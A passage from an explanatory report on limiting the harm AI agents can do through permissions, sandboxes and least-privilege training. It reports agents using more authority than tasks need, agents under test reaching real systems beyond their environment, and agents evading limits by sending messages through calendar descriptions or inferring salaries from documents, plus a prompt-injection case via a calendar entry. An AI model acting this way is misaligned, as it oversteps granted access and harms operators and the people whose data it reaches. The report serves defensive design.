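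The subject of the work made little difference. Averaged over the models, the rate was 31% for coding and 28% for databases, while individual models ranged from 6% to 66% on coding. Yang and colleagues found that instructions helped only a little once tools began to fail. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) trained a small model to use less authority, which cut the rate of excess authority by 7 percentage points on 400 tasks. They conclude that such training doesn't replace permission checks and sandboxing.

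### Why coding is harder to confine

Some software tasks need very little access. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of summarising a repository's open issues, which takes two read-only tools. But an agent that writes and repairs programs usually needs a command line, which makes a list of permitted tools or operations much less useful. If the shop let its coding agent only edit files and run tests, the agent could still write a test that deletes a database table, and running that test would be allowed.

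The limits on a coding agent therefore have to come mainly from its credentials, network and data. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex has network access off by default, that Claude Code's sandbox can restrict an agent to certain folders and approved hosts, and that Devin works in an isolated environment with its own command line, editor and browser. An agent in such an environment, with no password to any live system, could do as little damage at worst as the data-analysis agent with the read-only copy. If a company ran all its coding agents this way, the task class "coding" would predict severity well.

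Some coding work requires access to the live system, though, such as deploying a fix or changing how the shop stores addresses. The company could separate that work from "coding in a sandbox" and put it in its own class, "deployment to the live shop", where a person must approve each change.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current language models. They propose giving up some generality instead. In one of their six designs, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted text. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to a manager, it plans to read the calendar and then email the manager. A malicious calendar entry can't add another tool call, but it can still change what the email says. This design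 would suit routine office work much better than debugging, where the agent can't choose its next step until it has seen the result of the previous one.

### When the barrier fails or doesn't apply

A bound based on permissions holds only while the permissions do. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had reached real systems outside their intended environment. If S is the worst loss inside the environment, T the worst loss outside it, and q the chance per task that isolation fails, then

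average harm per task ≤ S + q × T

Using the earlier figures of 10 minutes for a test database and 60,000 for a live one, if isolation fails in one task in 10,000, the limit rises from 10 minutes to 16. This is still far below 60,000, so imperfect isolation is worth having, but someone planning for the worst case can't ignore the live database.

An agent can also cause harm without breaking any limit. Anthropic's submission to NIST describes an agent without email access that sends a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation, and another that is barred from the personnel system but works out people's salaries from budgets, offer letters and public information. A list of these agents' permissions would include "edit calendar" and "read shared documents", and a reviewer might well rate both as minor.

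Permissions can't stop a wrong answer either. The Carnegie Mellon team found that symbolic guardrails couldn't enforce some rules, including those against made-up information. Such errors are easier to catch in some kinds of work. Reid and colleagues point out that software can often be checked automatically and its errors tend to surface quickly, whereas checking legal work takes a qualified lawyer. The data-analysis agent with the read-only copy could still report a wrong figure that somebody acts on.
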